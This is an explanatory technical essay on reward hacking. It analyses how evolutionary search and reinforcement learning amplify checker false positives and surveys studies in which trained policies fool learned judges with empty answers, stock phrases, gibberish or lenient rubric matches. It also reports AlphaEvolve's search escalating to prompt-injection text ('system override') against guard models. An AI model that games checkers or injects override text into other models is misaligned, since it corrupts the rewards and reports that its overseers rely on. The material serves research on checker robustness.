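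The n-fold limit assumes that every candidate comes from the same distribution. In evolutionary program search, the distribution changes between rounds, even though no model's weights change. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve starts with a few simple programs. A language model receives some of the better-scoring ones and writes modified versions, and a checker runs and scores each new program. The high scorers are the starting point for the next round.

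Each round is a filter, so the n-fold limit applies to it, but relative to what the language model would write when shown that round's starting programs. Over r rounds with n candidates each, the limits multiply, so a particular sequence of changes can become up to n^r times as likely as it would be without selection. Four rounds of 100 candidates allow a factor of 100 million, while a single best-of-400, which uses the same number of samples, allows a factor of 400.

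Suppose that exploiting a flaw in the checker takes four changes to a program, and that the language model makes the next required change once in 100 attempts. The chance of getting all four in one attempt is then one in 100 million, and ordinary sampling would need about 69 million candidates for a 50% chance of success. If each change raises the score a little, a search that keeps the highest-scoring program from each round needs about 100 candidates per change, or 400 in all. If the score rises only once all four changes are in place, keeping the highest-scoring program doesn't help.

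By this argument, this kind of search belongs with training, because the distribution of candidates changes, unlike in filtering. The language model stays the same, but its input changes every round based on the checker's verdicts, so the distribution shifts toward whatever scores well, including false positives.

AlphaEvolve's checker also scores far more candidates than its language model writes. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program the model writes has a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, to search for a mathematical object better than the best found so far. The program's score is that of the best object it finds. A single call to the language model can therefore lead to a search through millions of objects.

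### What the search exploited

Georgiev and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. They also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem.

One flaw was in the first problem they tried, which asked for a function with certain extreme properties. The checker estimated integrals from a finite set of points, and the search could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular one whose integrals were estimated so badly that it scored higher than any real solution could.

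Another problem was to find how few triangles a network can have for a given density of connections. The search produced 100 networks, and the checker plotted each as a point, with connection density on one axis and triangle density on the other. It then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area scoring better. But the true boundary bulges upward in places, and a straight line across a bulge passes below it, through triangle densities that no network can have. The search spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible. Georgiev and colleagues noticed the problem because they knew the true boundary, and the reported area was smaller than the area under it.

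In two further experiments, the score depended on a cheap language model. One was a guessing game in which a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. For a small fee, the program could put simple questions to a model that knew the function and had been told not to reveal it. Certain phrasings led the model to state the function anyway, and the best programs got it to do so fastest.

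The other experiment was a logic puzzle about three guards and three doors, with prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and one told the truth only about the first door. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door, and its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. The search soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged $83 because the cheap models that played the guards answered some of the complicated questions wrongly.

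Later versions reworded the questions, at first only for clarity, which raised the average to $93 and then $94. AlphaEvolve's language model then proposed prompt injection, writing text that gets another model to disregard its instructions. One version included a request that the guard answer as if it were the truthful one, and it averaged $98. Another included a claim that there had been a system error, and it averaged $103. The last included an announcement of a system override that suspended the guard's personality, and it won the full $110 every time.

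This sequence is the compounding described above. Each rewording scored a little higher than the last, so the search could move in small steps from honest questions to an elaborate trick that a single draw would have been unlikely to produce. The score kept rising throughout, so nothing in it marked the point where the honest questions became a trick. These individual cases don't show how often such exploits occur, but they show that an exploit requires neither a learned checker nor a change to the generator's weights.

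### Closing the gaps

Most of the repairs made the checker stricter or limited what the search could propose. For the triangle problem, Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with bounds that mathematicians had already proved, and the search then converged on the correct curve. For the irregular functions, they recommend allowing only step functions with fixed step sizes. With that restriction, the search beat the previous records on several related problems.

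Stricter checking takes more computation, so an engineer may want a fast checker during the search and a slower one for the final result. In one problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast checker that used rounded decimal numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. In another, they evaluated polynomials at a limited number of points during the search and at more points afterwards. A strict final check can keep a false positive out of the results, but it can't recover the effort the search put into it.

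An exact checker can also leave out cases that matter. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a way of tiling square grids that worked for every grid size, but they scored its programs only on sizes that were perfect squares. It found optimal tilings for all perfect squares, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on three other problems, assigns this work to the mathematician, who has to design a checker whose score reflects the intended mathematics. Once the checker is correct, the search can propose anything. A correct checker is possible when the property can be computed exactly, but the guessing game relied on cheap language models that had no exact equivalent. Georgiev and colleagues stopped the leak by restricting the model to yes-or-no answers. The model was still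 often wrong, especially about complicated functions, and the search produced less reliable programs than they had hoped.

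## Why would training move a generator toward the checker's mistakes?

Under ideal conditions, training wouldn't move a generator toward the checker's mistakes. Suppose the checker only accepts or rejects, training includes a KL penalty, and training finds the best possible policy. Among the outputs the checker accepts, false positives then make up the same share as they would under filtering. This is a serious objection to the argument that training needs a robust checker. The argument works only if real training differs from the ideal in a way that favours false positives.

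### Ideal training is filtering

Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the base distribution, r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take any policy π and write out its KL divergence from π\*:

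KL(π ‖ π\*) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − (average reward)/β + ln Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The left side is the quantity that training maximises. On the right, Z doesn't depend on π, and the last KL divergence is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise. So π\* is the only policy that maximises the left side.

If the checker only accepts or rejects, r(y) is 1 or 0. The formula multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, whether or not the answer is correct. The table shows the result for the running example. The hacked share is the fraction of accepted candidates that are false positives.

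| β | Correct | False positives | Rejected | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 30% | 2% | 68% | 6.25% |
| 1 | 52.6% | 3.5% | 43.9% | 6.25% |
| 0.5 | 72.8% | 4.9% | 22.3% | 6.25% |
| 0.2 | 92.4% | 6.2% | 1.4% | 6.25% |
| 0.05 | 93.75% | 6.25% | almost 0% | 6.25% |

The last row matches what filtering gave. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that, in general, the ideal policy approaches the "filtered model", the distribution that filtering produces, as β approaches zero. Korbak and colleagues describe filtering as the simplest way to sample from such a target without training. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) restates the result for false positives: for each problem, ideal training leaves the hacked share unchanged at every value of β.

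The KL penalty slightly favors keeping the false positives. A policy that produced only correct answers would get no extra reward, since the checker already accepts everything the filtered model produces. But it would be slightly further from the base distribution, which at β = 0.05 would lower its total by about 0.003.

### A rise that isn't a shift

The result holds for each problem separately, but the hacked share pooled over many problems can still rise. Suppose we pool the running example with the much harder problem from earlier, where only 0.1% of candidates are correct and about 97% of accepted ones are false positives. Before training, the checker accepts 32% of candidates on the running example and about 3% on the harder problem, so most accepted candidates come from the running example and the pooled hacked share is about 14%. After ideal training, the checker accepts nearly all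 candidates on both problems, and the pooled share rises to about 51%.

The generator has not shifted toward false positives on either problem. Filtering by sampling until the checker accepts an answer would also yield wrong answers about 51% of the time. Li and colleagues calculate that this effect alone could raise the pooled share by 0.057 in their experiment, which could be mistaken for reward hacking, so they measure the hacked share for each problem and then average.

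### Higher scores for false positives

The proof holds only if all accepted answers earn the same reward. Suppose instead that the checker scores false positives 1.0, correct answers 0.8 and other answers zero. The odds of a false positive against a correct answer start at 2 to 30. The formula for the ideal policy still holds, but it now multiplies these odds by exp(0.2/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | False positives as a share of false positives and correct answers |
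|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 78% |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 99.9% |

If correct answers scored 1.0 and false positives 0.8, the same formula would lower the share to 0.9% at β = 0.1. So scores help if they rank correct answers above false positives, and otherwise do damage. The effect depends on the score gap relative to β, so a small β can turn a slight preference for false positives into a large one. The same can happen with a yes-or-no checker if the engineer adds a small bonus for short answers and the false positives happen to be shorter.

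Best-of-n has the same weakness, but it needs many candidates for every problem. At β = 0.02, the trained policy is about 3.9 nats from the base distribution, roughly as far as best-of-134, but it generates only one answer per problem.

Changing the type of penalty doesn't necessarily help. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses a penalty that measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. The top-scoring strategy still gets nearly all the probability once the score gap is large enough compared with β. With the scores above and β = 0.02, the paper's bound implies that everything other than false positives gets at most 9.8% of the probability.

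Korbak and colleagues point out that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, however small their lead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a few outcomes to the goal of maximising average reward, with the KL penalty only counteracting it.

### Gradient steps favour common answers

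With a yes-or-no checker and no KL penalty, the training objective doesn't determine the hacked share. Dymetman notes that every policy that produces only accepted answers gets the maximum reward, so a policy that always produces the same false positive scores as well as one that produces only correct answers. The path training takes determines which of these policies it reaches. Many current recipes leave the penalty out.

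The path can be worked out for a very simple policy that has one adjustable number per answer, with each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its number. Let s be the acceptance rate. For a yes-or-no checker, a small gradient step changes an answer's number in proportion to π(y) × (r(y) − s). If answers 1 and 2 are both accepted, then

rate of change of ln(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂) × (1 − s).

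When the checker accepts two answers, both earn the same reward, but the more common one appears in more samples and gets more reinforcement, so it becomes even more common relative to the other. Li and colleagues call this "rich-get-richer" behaviour. It slows as the acceptance rate approaches 100%, because there is less left to learn.

This can lower or raise the hacked share. In the running example, suppose there is one correct answer, one false positive and one rejected answer. Following the equation until the checker accepts 99% of answers lowers the hacked share from 6.25% to about 0.5%, which is much better than filtering. But if the false positive starts at 20% and the correct answer at 5%, the hacked share rises from 80% to 98%.

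The equation applies to each answer separately. Suppose the 30% probability of a correct answer in the example is split evenly among 300 differently worded solutions, at 0.1% each, while the false positive is always the same stock phrase, with a probability of 2%. The stock phrase is 20 times as common as any one correct solution, so it gains on all of them, even though correct answers together are 15 times as common as the phrase. A language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each complete answer, so training on one wording will usually make similar wordings more likely too. That should reduce the disadvantage of correct answers that differ only in wording.

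The structure of the model also matters. Dymetman gives an example with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The checker accepts a sequence if the first and last symbols match, which is true of nine of the 27 sequences. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first symbol when choosing the last. It therefore can't represent the filtered model, but it can easily learn to repeat a symbol. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The six accepted sequences that don't repeat one symbol throughout, which have about 49% of the probability in the filtered model, almost disappeared.

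All nine sequences in this example are correct, so the collapse only reduced variety. But training kept the sequences that were easiest for the model to produce reliably, and with a flawed checker, the easiest accepted answer may be a false positive. Dymetman also found that gradient ascent could collapse at small β even when the model could represent the filtered distribution. A KL penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that training reaches the ideal policy.

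### Tricks that carry over between problems

A trained policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so reinforcing an answer on one problem changes the probability of similar answers on others, whereas a filter handles each problem separately. This is why training generalises, and it generalises from answers the checker wrongly accepts as much as from correct ones.

It can also work against a false positive. When a policy produces a trick on a problem where the checker rejects it, training lowers the trick's probability, and some of that decrease carries over to problems where the checker would have accepted it. Suppose that the policy uses a trick equally often on every problem, that the acceptance rate is s on every problem, and that the effects carry over equally between all problems. With the average reward subtracted, each use of the trick gets a weight of 1 − s where the checker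 accepts it and −s where it doesn't. If the checker accepts the trick on a share u of problems, the average push is

u × (1 − s) − (1 − u) × s = u − s.

The trick therefore gains from sharing if its success rate across problems is higher than the policy's current acceptance rate. When the acceptance rate is 50%, a trick that works on 80% of problems gains and one that works on 10% loses. When it reaches 95%, both lose. Only a trick that works on nearly every problem continues to be reinforced by other problems throughout training.

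Li and colleagues derive a more general version that weights each problem by how often the policy uses the trick on it and how strongly updates from that problem carry over. A trick that works on few problems can still become more common if the policy uses it mainly on those problems.

### Sixty-four multiplication problems

To test this, Li and colleagues used a task small enough to compute the probability of every answer exactly. The task had 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and 100 possible answers, the two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The policy was a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) with about 100,000 parameters. They first trained it on a mixture of correct and random answers, chosen so that the policy solved some problems most of the time and others almost never. They replaced 3% of this mixture with wrong answers that the checker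 would later accept. This base model was right 44% of the time and had a hacked share of 0.128.

For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The accepted wrong answer was different for each problem in one version of the experiment and the same for all 64 problems in another, with several versions in between. The false-positive rate was 1 in 99 in every version, so an engineer who measured only that rate would have rated all the checkers equally.

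The researchers trained the policy for 400 steps without a KL penalty, repeating each run ten times. When each problem had its own wrong answer, the average hacked share fell to 0.025 and the policy got 97.4% of answers right. When all problems had the same wrong answer, the hacked share ended at 0.160 and the policy got 84.0% right.

The increase from 0.128 to 0.160 is not reliable on its own, because the ten runs with the shared wrong answer ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median of 0.11 was below the base model's share. The gap between the two versions is more reliable, and it persisted across learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The table gives the average change in the hacked share at each learning rate. These runs used Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step for each parameter.

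| Learning rate | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All problems share one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| 0.03 | +0.331 | +0.651 (training became unstable) |

Training reduced both kinds of false positive when the steps were small and increased both when they were large. With intermediate steps, it reduced the false positives that worked on a single problem but greatly increased the one that worked on every problem. At learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003, the checker accepted nearly every answer from the policies trained with the shared wrong answer, so comparing rewards would not have shown that one rate was far worse than the other. The headline figures come from 0.001 because Li and colleagues chose the smallest learning rate that came close to the best reward, which they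 describe as a conservative choice.

The rise was clearer with other training methods. With GRPO, the average change rose from −0.103 for separate wrong answers to +0.663 for a shared one, crossing zero when about 27% of problems shared the wrong answer. With plain gradient steps, the policy trained with a shared wrong answer eventually produced it every time and got no problems right.

To check whether shared parameters were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems with the same wrong answer then made almost no difference. Even when all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the hacked share fell by 0.090 and accuracy was 95.9%. In a simpler control with separate numbers for each problem, GRPO and plain gradient steps lowered the hacked share slightly. This fits the rich-get-richer equation, since the correct answer was usually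 more common. Adam with large steps raised the hacked share by about 0.16, so some of the growth in false positives does not depend on shared parameters.

In another control, Li and colleagues changed only the checker. They trained a base model that produced the same wrong answer about equally often on every problem, and varied the number of problems on which the checker accepted it. Training suppressed the wrong answer even when the checker accepted it on half of the problems. In the main experiment, the base model had produced each wrong answer mostly on problems where the checker accepted it, so training on the other problems did less to suppress it.

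The formula u − s is only a rough guide to these results. Li and colleagues compared it, with a small correction, to the exact effect of other problems on each false positive. It got the direction right in 53% of cases, about as often as guessing. The general version got it right in 70%. It covers only the effect of producing the same wrong answer on different problems, and they found that other effects of shared parameters were about as large.

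### Two repairs of the same size

The experiment also shows that fixing the same number of checker errors can have very different results. Li and colleagues prepared a base model that produced two kinds of false positive. The checker accepted one wrong answer on all 64 problems, and it accepted 64 other wrong answers on one problem each. They then repaired the checker to reject either the shared wrong answer on every problem or the 64 separate ones. Either repair removed 64 accepted pairs of problem and wrong answer.

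At a learning rate of 0.001, the policy reached 98.7% accuracy after the first repair and 90.9% after the second. At 0.003, accuracy was 38 percentage points higher after the first repair (95% confidence interval 22 to 55). The checker accepted at least 97% of answers in all these cases, so no one could have told from the reward which repair was better. When each problem had its own parameters, the first repair's lead was only six points, which suggests that most of the larger gap came from sharing parameters across problems.

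For filtering on these problems, an engineer would compare the two repairs by how often the base model produced each kind of error. For training, the engineer would also consider whether the policy can learn one error and use it on many problems. But the experiment differs a lot from a real training run. Li and colleagues put the false positives into the base model themselves, and a shared error was always the same two digits. In a language model, a shared error would more likely be a habit, such as a stock phrase or a way of detecting tests. They have not tested their explanation on language models.

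### Training remembers

Suppose a trick has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the base distribution. Best-of-16 can raise that probability at most 16-fold, so it returns the trick on at most 0.016% of problems, or about one in 6,000. A training run that samples a million answers will produce the trick about ten times on average, and each time the checker accepts it, training makes it more likely to appear again.

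This compounds faster when each update is stronger. On average, the trick first appears after 100,000 samples. If each appearance doubled its probability, the next would take 50,000 samples, then 25,000, and the trick would be common within about 200,000. An unchanged generator would produce it about twice in that many samples. If each appearance raised the probability by only 1%, the trick would take about ten million samples to become common.

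GRPO gives rare successes more weight. If the checker accepts eight of 16 sampled answers to a problem, each accepted answer gets a weight of 1. If it accepts only one, that answer gets a weight of about 3.9. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a trick that succeeds on a problem where everything else fails. But on a problem like the running example, correct answers are so common that the checker may accept nearly everything before the trick has appeared more than a few times. If it accepts all 16 answers, they all get a weight of zero, so GRPO doesn't reinforce the trick.

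Rare tricks are therefore most likely to become common on problems that the generator can't yet solve. Because the generator uses the same parameters for every problem, it can then start using these tricks on problems it could have solved without them, particularly if a trick scores higher than a correct answer or works on almost every problem.

Training can't directly reinforce a trick that never appears in the sampled answers, because the policy gradient is an average over those answers. If a trick's probability is one in a billion, a run with a million samples has only a 0.1% chance of producing it. *SAGE* (2026) makes a similar point about ideal training with a KL penalty, which multiplies the base distribution and so mostly sharpens what the base model already does, with little exploration beyond that.

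The probability of a trick can change before the trick ever appears in training. If a policy earns more reward for shorter answers, it may gradually become more likely to give an empty one, even if it has never done so. Earlier training can also introduce a trick. Khalifa and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues cite, found that hacking demonstrations making up about 1% of the fine-tuning data were enough to prime a model for reward hacking. How likely a trick is at the start of training is therefore only a rough guide to whether the policy will learn it.

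### When the hacked share grows

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an exact condition for the hacked share to grow at a given moment. They assume a fixed checker with no false negatives and very small gradient steps without sampling noise. They sort answers into correct ones, false positives and rejected ones. For each group, they take the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of the group's total probability fastest. Call these directions v_C for correct answers, v_F for false positives and v_R for rejected answers. If h is the hacked share and s is the acceptance rate, then

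rate of change of ln(h/(1 − h)) = s(1 − s) × [ (v_F − v_C) · (v_C − v_R) + h × |v_F − v_C|² ].

The dot is a dot product, which is positive when two directions roughly agree and negative when they roughly oppose. Since s(1 − s) is positive, the hacked share grows exactly when the expression in square brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also makes false positives more likely relative to correct answers. Suppose a checker accepts any answer in the right format. A policy that learns the format from its correct answers will also get more of its wrong answers accepted, and if most of its answers were wrong to begin with, false positives may gain more than correct answers do. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It is the reinforcement false positives get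 because they are already among the accepted answers, and it grows with their share of those answers.

If leakage is negative, the hacked share grows only above a threshold:

h > −(v_F − v_C) · (v_C − v_R) / |v_F − v_C|².

For the simple policy with one number per answer and one answer in each group, leakage is −1 and the squared length is 2, so the threshold is 50%. The false positive therefore gains only if it is more common than the correct answer, which is the rich-get-richer rule again. In the running example, the hacked share is 6.25%, so it falls. With a different network whose leakage was −0.1 and whose squared length was the same, the threshold would be 5%, and the same starting share would grow. Neither the checker's accuracy nor its precision on the base distribution is enough to distinguish these two cases.

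Growth in the hacked share can lead to more growth, because a higher share makes the second term larger if the directions stay the same. But the directions change during training, so growth at one moment doesn't guarantee growth later. You also can't check the condition from the reward alone, because it depends on which accepted answers are wrong.

Correct answers can become more common at first even as the hacked share grows. Suppose the acceptance rate in the running example rises from 32% to 60% while the hacked share rises from 6.25% to 30%. Correct answers then rise from 30% to 42% of everything the policy produces. If the acceptance rate then reaches 95% and the hacked share 70%, correct answers fall to 28.5%. Moya and colleagues prove that correctness declines when the loss from the rising hacked share outweighs the gain from rising acceptance.

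This pattern appeared in a simple simulated task. When false positives made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, training improved both reward and correctness. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. An engineer who checked correctness only early in the 30% run would have concluded that training was working.

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was enough to pass. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

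The conditions in this experiment strongly favoured the false positives. The model had first been fine-tuned on examples that were 30% correct, 30% false positives and 40% rejected, so the trick was already common when reinforcement learning began. Copying was also much easier than applying the rules, and it worked on every prompt.

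## Which checkers were exploited once training began?

The multiplication and digit-replacement experiments show that training can amplify false positives that researchers have planted. They don't show whether training also finds false positives in checkers people would choose to use. Since 2025, several groups have trained generators on checkers that had done well on fixed data, then compared the checker's reward with the results of an audit, usually by a stronger model, to see whether the two diverged.

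### Five filters of almost equal quality

Huang and colleagues added a language model to one of their rule-based mathematics checkers. The model judged only the answers that the rules had rejected, so that it could accept correct ones in unusual formats. They tried four models. Three were generative checkers, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The fourth, xVerify-3B-Ia, was a discriminative checker, which gives its verdict directly.

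They made one of the generative checkers by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model. They had it judge answers to 1,000 problems, kept the judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's, and trained it on about 20,000 of them. Among answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%.

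The table shows how each combination did on fixed answers to DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, and what happened when it supplied the reward. A 32-billion-parameter model generated the fixed answers. Huang and colleagues trained a smaller policy, Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO with no KL penalty. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o audited the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems.

| Checker | Precision | Correct answers accepted | Reward compared with the audit |
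|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 99.5% | 93.5% | Stayed close |
| Rules and the untrained 1.5B model | 98.6% | 96.8% | Stayed close |
| Rules and the fine-tuned 1.5B model | 98.3% | 97.3% | Moved apart after about 450 steps |
| Rules and general-verifier (generative) | 99.4% | 98.7% | Stayed close |
| Rules and xVerify-3B-Ia (discriminative) | 99.2% | 97.7% | Never more than 0.004 apart |

On these answers, a filter that picked at random from those the checker accepted would pick a correct one at least 98.3% of the time with any of the five checkers. An engineer might prefer the fine-tuned 1.5B model to the untrained one because it accepts slightly more correct answers.

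The checkers differed far more clearly once training began. After about 450 steps, the reward from the fine-tuned checker jumped, while the score from GPT-4o's audit showed no such gain and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text. Its best checkpoint averaged 55.6% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for training on the rules alone and 57.3% for training on the rules plus the untrained model. The exploit therefore removed most of the benefit of adding a learned checker.

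The same checker failed on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, another mathematics dataset, the reward diverged from the audit at about step 400, and the best score was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the rules alone. On a set of general science questions, the reward and the audit diverged after about 200 steps. The resulting policy scored 35.9% on a graduate-level science test, slightly below its score of 36.4% before training.

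### Did fine-tuning for accuracy make the checker easier to fool?

To compare the checkers' weaknesses, Huang and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of adversarial answer for 471 problems and counted how often each checker accepted them. Fine-tuning the 1.5B model raised the success rate of five of the six representative kinds. The rate rose from 21.7% to 35.0% for misleading opening phrases and from 5.3% to 16.1% for instructions addressed to the checker.

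The success rate of the sixth kind, gibberish, fell from 20.8% to 10.6%. Yet gibberish was one of the two exploits that the policy trained against the fine-tuned checker learned, and the policy trained against the untrained model didn't learn it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the untrained model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same starting model learned to write gibberish when the fine-tuned checker rewarded it. The percentages are averages over many different strings, and a policy needs to find only one that works reliably.

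Fine-tuning may not be the only cause, either. In the accuracy tests, only the fine-tuned model was given the original problem, not the untrained one. If training used the same prompts, this difference in prompts could account for part of the gap between the models.

The discriminative checker was both accurate and hard to fool, so greater accuracy does not always make a checker less robust. Its developers had also fine-tuned it to judge answers, and its precision on rule-rejected answers was 90%, compared with 73% for the fine-tuned 1.5B model. Yet the six kinds of adversarial answer fooled it at most 1.1% of the time. A version with only half a billion parameters was about as hard to fool, so the checker's larger size does not explain its robustness. Huang and colleagues think that a misleading answer can steer a generative checker's written reasoning, whereas a discriminative checker has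 no such intermediate step.

### Empty answers and stock openings

A much larger judge can also fail this way. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, to compare each answer with the reference answer and reply yes or no. Before training, the judge accepted 99.9% of correct answers. They trained a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on 500 problems from MATH. Each run produced 8,000 answers over 500 steps, 16 per step, and the policy never saw an example of an answer that fooled the judge.

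In five of ten runs, the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers, which the researchers count as a collapse. On GSM8K's simpler problems, three of ten runs collapsed. Across all 20 runs, 88% of the wrong answers the judge accepted were empty, and others imitated the formatting of a chat transcript.

The ten runs on MATH differed only in their random seed, so which ones collapsed seems to have been a matter of chance. An engineer who tried this judge in three runs would have a one-in-eight chance of seeing no collapse. The MATH runs averaged 655 false positives, but Gupta and Joshi give a median of only 168, so a few very bad runs account for most of the total.

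A stronger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, fooled the judge less often. Three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, just short of the threshold for a collapse, and precision averaged 85%. It solved more of the problems, so it presumably had less reward to gain from fooling the judge.

Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025). During training, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same short phrase, which usually introduces reasoning but had none after it. On fixed tests, such phrases and single symbols led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 81% of the time on average. The figure was 67% for Qwen2.5-72B, 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for o1, and larger judges weren't reliably safer.

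These exploits look nothing like ordinary attempts at a problem, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary attempts barely predicts whether the exploits will fool it.

### Attack tests can rank checkers the wrong way round

An engineer could also test a checker on adversarial answers before training, but the results will be misleading if the policy finds exploits of a different kind. Li, Wu and Liu collected strings that fooled general-purpose judges and tried them on specialised checkers. Omni-Judge did worst, with at least one string fooling it on more than 96% of the problems in three of the four datasets. General-verifier did best, and no string fooled it on as many as 4% of the problems in any dataset.

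Training reversed the order. All five runs that used general-verifier as the reward collapsed. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, general-verifier supplied one and approved the solution. The strings could hardly have revealed this weakness, because it depends on a missing answer rather than on added text. Training on Omni-Judge did not collapse, because the small policy never produced the kind of string that fools Omni-Judge.

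Huang and colleagues got good results using what appears to be the same general-verifier as a reward. In their setup, rules judged each answer first, and the learned checker received only the solution's final answer, so it may never have had to judge an unfinished solution. Their policy was also 14 times as large. Whether training exploits a checker depends on the policy and on what the checker is given, as well as on the checker itself.

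Process reward models, learned checkers that score the individual steps of a solution, show a similar mismatch. A gradient attack uses a checker's internal calculations to find the input changes that would raise its score fastest. Gupta and Joshi cite *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), where one process reward model withstood these attacks but a policy still exploited it during training.

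The resulting text is usually nothing like what a language model would write. Li, Wu and Liu put its perplexity, a measure of how surprising text is to a language model, at between one million and 100 million. At a perplexity of one million, each token (a word or part of a word) has a typical probability of one in a million, so a ten-token string has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁰. A policy would never sample such a string, so training couldn't reinforce it.

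Resistance to gradient attacks is useful evidence about an attacker with access to the checker's internals, but weak evidence about training, because a policy searches among the fluent answers that it already has some chance of writing. In Tiwari and colleagues' training experiment, rephrasing the answers removed 43% of the reward gain, so much of the gain had come from wording instead of better reasoning. *VeriGate* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), also in the survey, used a process reward model to reward whole solutions. The reward diverged from the policy's true performance, and with a policy of 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%.

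### Leniency instead of tricks

Some exploited checkers reject nonsense but give too much credit to answers that fall short, and a policy can learn to write more of those answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using medical and scientific questions that have no single correct answer. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met.

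The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, the open model GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies audited the judge. Every 25 steps, they measured the share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the judge since the previous checkpoint that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits that were wrong during training |
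|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The third column is a share of all criteria, but the last column covers only new credits, where mistakes are probably more concentrated. The high starting values with the weak judge therefore don't prove exploitation. The rise is better evidence, although the share of wrong credits could also rise because the policy had fewer real improvements left to make.

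A separate medical benchmark, HealthBench, supports the first explanation. The policy trained on the weak judge peaked on it at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the judge's reward kept rising. The policy trained on the strong judge was still improving at the end. The problem also appeared in larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, where the share of wrong new credits for medicine still started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

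Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a vague match in topic. These proportions barely changed during training, and they were almost the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes. The policy caused more of the kinds of error the judge was already making, rather than a new kind.

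A better judge can't make up for a poor rubric. Gupta and Joshi found that even after a policy was trained on a strong judge, other judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of the prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics gave too little weight to accuracy and concision.

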